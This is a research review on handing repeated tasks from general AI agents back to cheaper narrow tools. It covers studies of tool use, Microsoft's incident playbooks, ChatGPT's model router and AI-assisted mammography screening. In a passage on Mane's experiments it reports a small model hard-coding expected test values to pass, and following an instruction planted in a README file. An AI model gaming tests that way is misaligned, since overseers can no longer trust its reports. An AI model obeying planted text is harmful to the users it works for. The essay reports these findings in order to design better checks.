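Whether to repair or retire a tool depends on future savings, since the cost of building it is already spent. Recompiling the artists workflow would pay for itself after 32 runs if the new traces cost nothing. If changes usually break the tool before then, the task should stay with the agent. Including human time considerably raises the number of runs needed to break even, as it does for a new tool.

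Robotic process automation has long faced the same maintenance problem. Malik calls such automation brittle but gives no figures for upkeep. Lee cites a 2016 study of recorded web tests, which work in a similar way. In that study, Hammoudi and colleagues attributed the breakages mainly to fragile locators, the descriptions a program uses to find a button or field. In such cases, the procedure may still be right and only the locator needs a patch. Suh and colleagues reduce this problem by describing a button in words and having a model find it on the screen, though this requires a model call.

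### Losing the ability to do the task

One objection to handing tasks to tools is that people and models may lose the ability to do them, leaving nobody to take over when a tool fails. The handback experiments described so far do not test this for people, because they measure the results of tools and agents. Wu's study suggests why losing this ability would matter, since most of the failures were found because somebody read the output and recognised that it was wrong, which requires knowing what a good result looks like.

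A general model doesn't forget a task through lack of practice, because giving the task to a tool doesn't change the model's parameters. But the general system can still become less able to do the task if the provider replaces the model, a password expires, or somebody deletes the agent's instructions because nobody seems to use them. Regular audits help here too, since they run the agent on real requests and expose these problems before the agent has to take the whole task back.

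A handback could also preserve knowledge for people. Du and colleagues expect scientists to teach their agents procedures and exceptions, which the agents can later explain to new users. A readable program could likewise preserve a procedure that only one employee knew. But reading a procedure is not the same as practising it, so a payroll clerk who may have to pay salaries by hand when both the tool and the agent fail should do so occasionally while both still work. This practice takes time, so it makes most sense for tasks where a delay would do serious harm.

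## Whether models step back of their own accord

In most published designs, engineers or the software around a model decide when a narrow tool takes over, but the model still makes some of these choices itself. For example, an agent with a calculator, a search engine and a folder of scripts decides at each step whether to use one of them or do the work unaided. *SMART* (2025) defined tool overuse as relying on tools for something the model could have done from its own knowledge. Underuse is answering unaided when a tool would have done better.

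These definitions assume that doing without the tool costs less, which is reasonable for a paid web search. In a handback, the tool costs less and the general system can already do the task, so the definitions would count every successful handback as overuse. Underuse is therefore more worrying for frontier retreat, and some of what researchers record as overuse is what a system designer would want.

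### Choosing between a tool and an answer

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. Each model first tried every problem ten times without help. If any of the ten answers was wrong, the researchers counted the model as needing a calculator for that problem. They then supplied a calculator and recorded when the model called it.

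| Model | Problems on which it needed the calculator | Called it when needed | Called it when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 26% | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models did most of the hard arithmetic problems without the calculator, and Llama-3.2-3B called it more often on problems it could solve alone than on those it couldn't. Many of Qwen3-8B's calls count as overuse, but they look sensible if the goal is to hand work back to a verifiable tool. Ten correct answers in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, so a reliable calculator may still be the safer choice.

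Larger models also choose badly when to use a tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, scored seven models with no tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. One task was to describe 500 entities from real chat logs, with web search as the tool. Given the choice, Mistral 3.1 never searched and scored 0.70, although it scored 0.83 when it had to search every time. GPT-5.5 chose to search for 32 percent of the entities and scored 0.85, the same as without any searches. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each entity, in hindsight, would have scored 0.94 and used searches for 39 percent. GPT-5.5 therefore searched about as often as it should have, but apparently for the wrong entities. Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is luck, because the model's answers vary from run to run and the hindsight score always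 counts the better one.

The calculator in their other tests was free and deterministic, which makes it more like a narrow tool. It helped only models that could use it properly. On word problems with large numbers, Llama 3.2 called the calculator 97 percent of the time and scored 0.02. When the researchers let the model call it on only 20 percent of the problems, the model scored 0.14.

*CodeSteer* (2025) describes GPT-4o underusing its code interpreter on problems of medium difficulty. The model multiplied small numbers in plain text and large ones with code, and got both right. For numbers in between, it still answered in text and was sometimes wrong. Many tasks that a model should hand back would fall in this range, where it succeeds often enough that nothing prompts it to use the more reliable method.

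Agents also tend to favour general tools over specialised ones. *PaperArena* (2025), a test of reasoning about scientific papers, found that agents relied heavily on web search and code execution. General tools can be the better choice. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks in a simulated software company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 44.9 percent at $1.20 per task with a catalogue of 60 specialised tools, and 69.4 percent at $0.37 with only a command line. But the catalogue's tools performed individual operations, so the agent still had to work out the sequence, which a compiled workflow sets in advance.

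### Knowing and acting

A model can judge correctly that it needs no tool and call one anyway. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required before letting it do the task. A language model can do 398 of the tasks, such as translating or summarising text, without tools. GPT-5.5 correctly said it needed no tool for 68 percent of these, but refrained from calling one on only 33 percent. On the 310 tasks that did require tools, it called exactly the right ones about 90 percent of the time.

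A model's eagerness to call tools could help with handing tasks back, since a designer may prefer that the model use a cheap, well-tested translation tool when one is available. But the same eagerness leads models to call tools that do not fit the request. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the leading models called a tool about 20 percent of the time when offered only irrelevant ones. A model with that habit would be poor at judging which requests to hand to a tool.

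Asking a model to be more selective doesn't work well either. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, told six open models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. In most cases, this reduced useful calls along with wasteful ones. For one Qwen model, each call avoided lowered accuracy 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Having the models first reason about whether they needed a tool helped on some easy tasks, but it broke tool use in Llama-3.1-8B, which described calls without making them, and its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent.

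The models' internal activity indicated whether a task needed a tool more accurately than their behaviour did. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read that activity just before the model began its reply. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used the classifier's output to start the reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". This cut tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. Cheng and colleagues likewise traced most of the mismatches they found to the step between recognising a need and acting on it. The classifier method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

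Giving a model a tool can also make it less accurate on questions the tool can't help with. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Without tools, the models answered 98.2 percent correctly. When they had a related but useless tool, such as one that looks up the current weather, the figure fell to 63.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent, although it called the tool in only 7.8 percent of cases. In one case it replied that it could only provide weather information.

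That result matters for fallback because some models seem to act as if they can do only what the tool can do. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B, however, lost almost nothing. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite to 64.4 percent, but the model also skipped some calls it should have made. Developers who add a narrow tool should therefore test the tool and retest the agent on nearby requests.

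### What training rewards

Rewarding a model for completed tasks can teach it to use tools more rather than do everything itself. Zeng and colleagues found this in models that could run Python while solving mathematics problems. They rewarded only the final answer, and a model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. The reward did not penalize tool calls, so the model gained from any call with even a slight chance of helping.

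They then subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each call. Across three mathematics tests, the average number of rounds fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in the smaller model and rose by about one point in the larger.

Training can evidently change how often a model uses a tool, but neither reward would train a model to hand tasks back sensibly. The second penalizes tool calls but not the text the model writes, so a model could avoid the penalty by working through a long calculation in text. A reward based on the decision rule for guards would penalize tool use, the model's own work and errors.

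It would also have to cover more than a single task. Zeng and colleagues score each problem separately, as most benchmarks do, so a model that uses tokens to write a script that will save work on later tasks gets no credit for it.

### Keeping a script for next time

To step back from a repeated chore, a model has to notice the repetition, write a tool itself rather than just call one that somebody else supplied, and suggest that the user run it without a model. Coding agents are best placed to do this because they routinely write scripts.

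Coding agents often write nearly the same script more than once within a single task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 attempts to fix software bugs. Claude Code wrote a near copy of an earlier script in 21 percent of its tasks, and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simpler open-source agent, did so in 51 to 68 percent, depending on the model. Many of the copies were throwaway checks of a few lines, which may not be worth saving to a file.

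Some of this behaviour comes from the product rather than the model. Claude Code's built-in instructions include "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal." This keeps a user's project tidy but also discourages the agent from leaving a reusable tool behind. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general principles for agents, including one to keep and revise scripts instead of writing similar ones. The principles reliably lowered costs in six of eight settings, by 8 to 42 percent. Rules that the agents derived from their own traces reliably did so in only three, by at most 22 percent, perhaps because the rules were tied to the details of particular tasks.

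Agents neglect their earlier work across sessions too. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five programming tasks, in which later tasks could build on functions from earlier ones. Each request listed the functions the agent had already written. The agents read nearly all of them, yet the share they reused fell from 83.9 to 69.1 percent by the fifth task. By then, in half of the series, an agent had duplicated existing logic instead of calling it. The test pass rate barely changed, so a developer looking only at test results would have missed the duplication.

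Mak and colleagues gave agents a permanent folder and explicitly prompted them to save reusable tools in it. Over runs of 174 or 480 office tasks, the agents made between 10 and 32 tools per run and used 44 to 100 percent of them again in later tasks. Scores did not improve, and average token use rose in three of the four comparisons. However, the tasks were all different, so a saved tool could do only a small part of a later one. A tool would be much more likely to be worth making for a task that repeats, such as a weekly chore.

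None of these studies shows whether an agent would offer a user a script for a recurring chore, and no published experiment seems to test this. An experiment could have a simulated user request the same job in 12 separate sessions, with new data each time. To notice the repetition, the agent would need access to its files and conversations from earlier sessions. Half of the jobs would follow a fixed procedure, such as filling in a sales spreadsheet. The other half would look just as regular but need fresh judgement, such as answering customers' complaints.

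The researchers would record when the agent first offered a script, whether the script worked on the following week's data, and whether the agent suggested running it without a model. Offering a script for the complaints would count as an error. Repeating the test with an instruction to look for recurring work would separate agents that cannot spot a stable task from agents that can but do not mention it. Changing the spreadsheet's format in the eighth session would show whether the agent took the job back. The timing of an offer also matters, because a workflow that needs 31 to 50 runs to break even is not worth building for a job that will end after 12.

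### Developers' rules and incentives

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the parts closest to this question set limits on what the models may do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, says the model should stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. It also says it is better for Claude to report that it cannot do a task than to get round a safeguard. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec say agents should work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and says a model should fail the task rather than work around the rules.

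These provisions apply when a model lacks permission or has no legitimate way to finish a task. Neither is true of the weekly alarm, where the user wants the job done and the agent is allowed to do it and succeeds. An agent can therefore work out the whole procedure from scratch every week without breaking any of the provisions.

Commercial incentives depend on how users pay. If a provider charges by the token, a good handback removes most of its income from the task, about 99 percent for the artists workflow. Under a flat monthly fee, the same handback saves the provider money. Hu and colleagues cite reports that some subscribers use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of model time on a monthly plan, that OpenAI was losing money on subscriptions, and that Anthropic limited the use of Claude Code. Providers with such customers have a reason to want their models to write scripts. So do large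 buyers that pay by use. Uber reportedly spent its annual budget for AI coding in four months.

Users may also prefer one assistant for everything to a collection of small programs they have to remember and maintain. To accommodate this, the tool can run behind the same conversation after a handback. But the user may then not know whether the agent or a script produced an answer, and so may not think to check for the kinds of mistakes scripts make.

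### Who should decide

One view is that stepping back should be part of a model's character, like honesty about what it has done. The best argument for this is that the model is often the only one in a position to detect that this week's request resembles last week's. A network operator at Microsoft has engineers who can study its traces, but a person with a phone assistant does not, and no designer will foresee every household's chores. Hu and colleagues' results lend this view some support, since a few general principles worked across different agents and models. But those principles were instructions in a prompt, and nobody has shown that training would produce the same habit.

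The opposing view is that system designers should decide when a model hands off a task, because they can test that decision. A model's own choices about tools are hard to test once and then rely on. By Cheng and colleagues' standard, Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often, but on factual questions with a search tool, its more common error was failing to search. Adding one sentence to the prompt nearly tripled Flash-Lite's correct answers. Each new model could change these habits. Malik's rule avoids this problem because it bases autonomy on a playbook's record and ignores the model's opinion.

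Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest another reason to favour the designers. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity could usually predict whether the model needed help, but they were much worse at predicting whether a tool would provide it. Whether a model needs help depends on the model and the task, but whether a tool will help also depends on what it returns. In a handback, the gate's results and the audits show how well the tool works, and a model can use this evidence only if somebody supplies it.

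The two views conflict less if the model proposes handbacks and something else approves them. A bad proposal wastes a build and perhaps some of a reviewer's time, whereas a bad decision to switch can cause weeks of unnoticed errors. A company can send proposals through the same gate as any other candidate tool. For a person without engineers, the assistant's software would have to provide the gate. For example, it could run the proposed alarm script on past requests in a copy of the phone's settings, show the user the results, and ask before switching.

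## What deployed systems show

Most of the experiments described so far used benchmarks, simulated apps or short streams of requests. Systems in daily use are a better test of whether a handback lasts, because they face real requests and unplanned changes. But they rarely have a control group, and the people who report on them often built them.

### Microsoft's network incidents

Malik's system resolves tens of thousands of incidents a month in Microsoft's cloud network. At launch, the agent investigated essentially every incident. Eight months later, deterministic playbooks handled about 45 percent of runs, hybrid playbooks about 30 percent and the agent about 25 percent. Agent cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending on the agent fell by roughly 40 percent or more (2 × 0.3 = 0.6).

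The new mix of runs would by itself save about this much. Suppose an agent run takes 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000, the middle of Malik's ranges. The average incident then takes 0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400 tokens, which is 72 percent less than at launch. However, the incidents that stay with the agent are probably harder than average. If they take 40,000 tokens each, the saving is only 64 percent, and something else must explain the rest.

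Falling prices are one possible explanation. If prices fell by 71 percent a year, the quality-adjusted rate mentioned earlier, a company that kept moving to new models would pay 56 percent less for the same work after eight months, even with no handbacks. Malik does not separate the effect of prices from that of the playbooks.

A change in the kinds of incident could also have contributed to the shift to playbooks. Suppose the agent handled all 100 incidents at launch and 50 of 200 later. Even if playbooks handled all 100 extra incidents, they must also have taken over half of the original 100, provided incidents of those kinds kept arriving at the same rate. The extra incidents therefore can't explain the whole shift, though they may have made the percentages look better.

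The easiest incidents probably moved first, because simple, frequent ones meet the requirements for promotion soonest. The remaining incidents may be much harder to hand back, so the first eight months are a poor guide to the next eight. Comparing failure rates between types of playbook would also be misleading, because deterministic playbooks could fail less often just by handling easier incidents.

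Malik reports three results about quality:

- The system resolves over 90 percent of common incident categories without a person. This counts categories instead of incidents, and leaves out the uncommon ones.
- The average time to resolve an incident fell from hours to minutes. Agent runs already took only seconds to minutes, so faster playbooks can't account for most of this. Less waiting for people to investigate or approve repairs is a likelier cause.
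- Fewer than 5 percent of repairs were false positives, and none had an effect that customers could see. This is a ceiling for the whole system. The rate could have risen from 1 to 4 percent over the eight months without crossing it, and at 20,000 repairs a month it would allow almost 1,000 mistaken ones.

All of this evidence comes from one organisation, without a controlled comparison, as Malik acknowledges. Malik is the paper's only author and works in the Microsoft division that runs the network. A control group would be easy to add. The system could keep sending the agent a random 5 percent of the incidents that a playbook can handle, and the team could compare the two groups on cost, time and mistaken repairs. Random assignment would remove the advantage playbooks have from getting the easy incidents.

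### Does each promotion make the system safer?

Malik argues that each promotion keeps or improves all four safety properties the team tracks: how fully the team can audit a run, how reproducible the run is, how the system limits the damage from a wrong action, and whether following the rules depends on a person being present. Every type of playbook leaves a full trace, so promotion doesn't reduce auditability. Runs become more reproducible, and engineers can check deterministic code before it runs instead of catching mistakes during the run.

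These four properties are advantages, but none of them measures how often the system does harm. A playbook that restarts the wrong router can leave a full trace, do the same thing every time and pass every check on the format of its commands. It can also repeat the mistake on many devices within seconds.

The argument is weakest for the move from agent to hybrid. An agent must wait for a person's approval before it changes anything, whereas a hybrid playbook relies on schema validation to limit damage. Validation can reject a command that lacks a device name, but it can't check whether the device needs restarting. The system therefore removes human judgement at the earlier promotion, which by default requires less evidence than the later one and no human review of the new playbook. An organisation could avoid this by keeping human approval for the riskiest actions until somebody has reviewed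 the code.

To test the claim properly, the team would have to compare the rate of harmful actions for the same class of incident before and after promotion. The published false-positive rate does not allow this comparison because it covers the whole system. A playbook can also become less safe after promotion, as when the firmware update broke one of Microsoft's.

### Systems that were narrow from the start

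Limits on what agents may do are common beyond Microsoft. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Their main survey results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 16 followed a workflow that developers had set in advance. One helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works out how to complete each step but cannot change the sequence.

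Most of these systems used structured workflows from the start. Pan and colleagues explain that teams were adapting existing business processes, so they knew the sequence of steps before they built the agent. Alibaba's engineers started in the same way. Teams that start this way have no earlier agent to compare their results with. The figure of 16 out of 20 shows that structured workflows are common in deployed systems, but not how often teams move a task from an agent to such a workflow.

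Some retreat may happen during development. In the survey, research prototypes took more steps without human intervention than deployed systems did, and 68 percent of the deployed systems took at most ten. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that developers try more autonomy early on and reduce it before deployment. But the survey compared different systems, so the difference may instead arise because the most autonomous prototypes never reach users. Researchers would have to follow the same systems from prototype to production to find out.

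The teams chose workflows mainly for control and reliability. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, mostly among the most capable available, and said these cost very little to run compared with the experts whose time they saved. One of the other teams had so much infrastructure maintenance to automate that a commercial model would have been too expensive, so it trained its own model and ran it on GPUs the company already had.

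Many of the teams would have found it hard to run a gate, because 15 of the 20 had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Those 15 relied instead on user trials, user feedback and monitoring. In regulated fields, building such a set could take months of expert work. Two teams did have something close to the audits described earlier. A model rated its confidence in each output, and experts checked the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest.

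These numbers are a rough guide to practice in 2025, because Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Rising bills and cheaper models

By the middle of 2026, the cost of running models had become a serious concern for many companies. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, reports that in the spring, technology executives had treated heavy use of AI as a sign of a good employee, and Meta had run an internal competition that rewarded it. By July, companies were finding that costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, said token costs at large client companies were doubling almost every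 other month. Wang gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200 a month each, or $4 million a month.

The companies that O'Brien describes mostly looked for cheaper ways to call a model. Wang complained that people used one of the most capable models even to write emails. Companies were searching for routers that would send easy requests to cheaper models, and others turned to Chinese models with downloadable weights. A general model still does the work in these cases, so they are not handbacks. They show that companies have a stronger reason to hand tasks back to narrower tools than they did in 2025, but not that companies are doing so.

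*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes how Mane, an engineer at the streaming company Philo who also runs agents at home, divides work among models. A frontier model plans and reviews, a rented open-weight model reads large amounts of text, and a 27-billion-parameter model on Mane's own machine makes changes that are already specified. Mane calls deciding what is correct "judgment" and carrying out a specified task "labor". A step counts as judgment if nobody can write the test for its result before it runs.

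That distinction is useful for handbacks too, because a gate can check a step whose test exists in advance. Mane gives labour to cheaper models, but some of it may not need a model at all. At Philo, for example, an assistant gathers dashboards and recent changes before deciding what caused a fault. If the sources are always the same, a short script could gather them.

The small model was nearly as good as a frontier model at applying a change that Mane had written down, but it could not be trusted to check its own work. Mane gave it a task where an honest attempt would fail the test. In 10 of 13 configurations, the agent hard-coded the expected value to pass. In another experiment, it followed a harmless instruction planted in a project's README file 16 times out of 20. Mane tried the first task on only one family of models, so the numbers may not hold for others. Even so, a gate should hide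 some of its test cases from the model that writes the tool.

Mane has a frontier model review the work, and limits what it reads to the change and the specification. If it read everything the small model read, the company would pay the frontier model's higher price for the same tokens. Some mistakes begin before the review, when a step only looks mechanical. For example, "Update the config to match" may require deciding which of two settings was intended. A cheap model will pick one, and later steps will rely on it. Mane recommends tracking the share of each model's output that reviewers accept without changes, since a fall in that share may be the only sign that quality has slipped.

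ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) quotes Gartner analyst Anushree Verma, who believes that AI tools for a specific workflow give a return on investment but general office assistants do not. Verma offers no data for this, and part of the difference may be that returns from workflow tools are easier to measure. A company can time how long support tickets take before and after it introduces a tool, but the few minutes an assistant saves on each email are harder to measure because they are spread across the whole workforce.

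Verma also warns that companies can lose track of the many small agents their departments create. Gartner predicts that the average company among the world's 500 largest will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, compared with fewer than 15 in 2025. The forecast may be far too high, but a large collection of narrow tools would create the same problem. If each of 150,000 tools needed one minute of attention a month, looking after them would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time employees.

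### Automatic switching in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced automatic switching between models in ChatGPT. The system mostly deferred up, to a stronger model, but it shows how people react when a system makes the choice for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on signals including when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness.

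GPT-5's router was supposed to spare users a long menu of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". The router stopped working for part of a day during the launch, and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, Altman said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Presumably the fast model was answering questions that should have gone to the reasoning model. If the guard for a narrow tool breaks, every request should go to the general system, which costs more but avoids this loss of quality.

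Many complaints had little to do with the breakdown. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users missed their favourite older models and resented having less control. Some suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, thought some answers might be contradictory because the router was sending parts of one query to different models, but could not confirm this.

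OpenAI began making changes the next day. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Altman promised to adjust how the router selected models, show more clearly which model was answering, and make the reasoning model easier to request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record the changes made over the following year.

| Date | Change to automatic switching |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Becomes the default with the launch of GPT-5 |
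| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking |
| 11 December 2025 | Removed for the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan |
| 17 March 2026 | Becomes an option in a settings menu on paid plans |
| 14 September 2026 | Removed for the Plus and Pro plans, except for safety purposes |

OpenAI said the December change was meant to give users more choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The router had also raised OpenAI's costs. Shortly after the launch, Altman said use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers.

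A router can therefore pick the more accurate model and still make users unhappy. The decision rule given earlier for guards includes money and errors but leaves out waiting. If the extra wait for the general system costs the user w, the narrow tool is the better choice when

(e_t − e_g)L < a − r + w.

Since a script is usually much faster than an agent, waiting time is normally another reason to use it.

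How well the router chose is still unclear, because none of these accounts gives its error rate. Some of the anger may have been about GPT-5 itself. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4.

OpenAI's router also switched models for safety, sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its fast model, found that it now handled these conversations just as well, and began sending them to it for a quicker response. The fast model was not a narrow tool, but OpenAI tested it on one class of request before moving that class, as a handback should be done. In December, OpenAI removed this routing for free users because it judged its newer default model safe enough without it.

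A feature that OpenAI added in April 2026 is closer to a handback. When ChatGPT has a high-confidence answer ready for a common question, such as which football team has won the most Super Bowls, it can respond without using the person's past chats or memory. Users can turn the feature off. The release notes don't explain how the answers are produced or kept up to date, and a stored answer to the football question could become wrong after any Super Bowl.

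A handback also benefits from an off switch and a label that shows whether a tool or the general system gave the answer. The switch gives people control and provides evidence about the guard, because someone who rejects the tool's answer and asks the general system instead may have found a mistake.

### Thresholds in breast cancer screening

Researchers have tested selective deferral most rigorously in medicine, where they can track patient outcomes. In breast cancer screening, software helps decide how many people should read a mammogram, or whether to rely on the software's own reading. Because these systems hand cases to people, they provide evidence about how to set the threshold for deferral, but not about the value of replacing a general system with a narrow tool.

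CoDoC, an early example that researchers at Google described in 2023, learned from past cases when to accept an AI system's reading of a scan and when to defer to a clinician. On British mammograms, it produced 25 percent fewer false positives than the usual practice of having two people read each scan, without missing more cancers. The test used old records, so it could not show how the method would affect patients in a working clinic.

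The Swedish MASAI trial tested a simpler rule on women attending screening. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

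*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's main result. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They resemble silent errors because the woman had been told that nothing was wrong, although some may have been impossible to see at the time.

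| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises. That analysis also found that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

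The trial aimed to show that the interval cancer rate in the AI group was no more than 20 percent higher than in the other group. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial met its aim because the upper limit was below 20 percent. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval also includes no difference. There were roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, with about 53,000 women in each group.

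The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. It would still have reached 78.4 percent if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, but the European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

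Mammograms in the AI group had fewer readers, but those readers also had help from the software, so the result doesn't show what the threshold did by itself. The trial tested only one threshold, so it also doesn't show whether a second reading for scores of 9 would have been better. Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so when a woman with cancer got a low score, one person instead of two had a chance to notice the cancer. When a narrow tool acts alone, no person checks its result, which is a reason to give it a stricter threshold.

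Interval cancers take years to appear, so the researchers first looked for earlier signs of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and false-positive rates of 1.5 percent in both groups. The difference in detection was not quite statistically significant, but the analysis was meant to check that detection had not fallen. A company whose tool makes decisions with slow results, such as which customers should get a loan, could also use an early measure to decide whether to continue a trial, and wait for the repayments before making the handback permanent.

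A threshold that works for one software version may not suit the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, and the newer one gave 93.5 percent that score. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers seen by only one reader would fall from 12.9 to 6.5 percent. The update made almost no difference for interval cancers, about 45 percent of which scored 10 with either version. This update helped, but another could lower the scores of cancers, so a developer should retest the threshold whenever the model changes.

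A new location can also require a new threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a study of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers first tested the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the past ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A developer can test a guard in the same way, by recording which requests it would have sent to the tool while the general system still handles all of them.

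## How to measure a handback

Published studies most often measure success on held-out cases, which the compiler never saw. In their AppWorld tests, García-Carrasco and colleagues matched each held-out case to its workflow themselves, so solving all 30 is no evidence that a guard would pick the right workflow. El Yadouni and Li tried only two of the 56 recurring AppWorld tasks, and they think people deciding whether to adopt their method most need to know how many of the 56 it would compile.

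The measured cost per run depends on whether researchers compare medians or means, and on whether they include caching discounts. García-Carrasco and colleagues report a 98-fold saving based on medians. By the mean, the agent cost 139 times as much as the workflows. Both figures include a discount for text the provider had recently processed and cached, which made up 88 percent of the agent's input. At full price, the ratio of the means would be over 1,500.

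Li uses "coverage" to mean the share of a program's steps that run, so the contact program that saved no contact had 100 percent coverage. Coverage can also mean a share of requests, but it can still be high when the answers are bad, as it was with Jaber and Jaber's loose guard.

Malik proposes the ratio of deterministic, hybrid and agent-led runs as a measure of a platform's maturity. The ratio counts runs, so it depends on how engineers divide the work. If they split every deterministic playbook at Microsoft in two, the deterministic share would rise from 45 to 62 percent (90 of 145), even though no task had moved from one category to another.

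Trooskens and colleagues measure how much a system's output varies when it gets the same input 1,000 times. They use entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of runs that gave output i. If 950 runs give one output and the other 50 all give another, H is 0.29 bits with base-2 logarithms. If all 1,000 runs agree, H is zero, even if the output is wrong.

Li also compares success on first and second attempts. This comparison is closer to what a user cares about, but second attempts mix stored programs with fresh work by the agent. In one AndroidWorld run, the agent used a stored program for 8 of 13 tasks and worked out the other 5 again, so a change in total successes can't be credited to the programs alone.

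### Six measures

Six measures cover most of what these numbers leave out. Suppose the tool handles T of N requests and gets W of those wrong, and would have got R of the remaining requests right. As in the break-even count, C is the cost of building the tool, a is the cost of an agent run, r is the cost of a tool run, and u is the upkeep per tool run.

| Measure | Definition | Status |
|---|---|---|
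| Coverage | T / N | Established |
| Error among handed-back requests | W / T | Established |
| Missed handbacks | R / (R + T − W) | Proposed |
| Handback delay | Requests between the task becoming stable and the tool taking over | Proposed |
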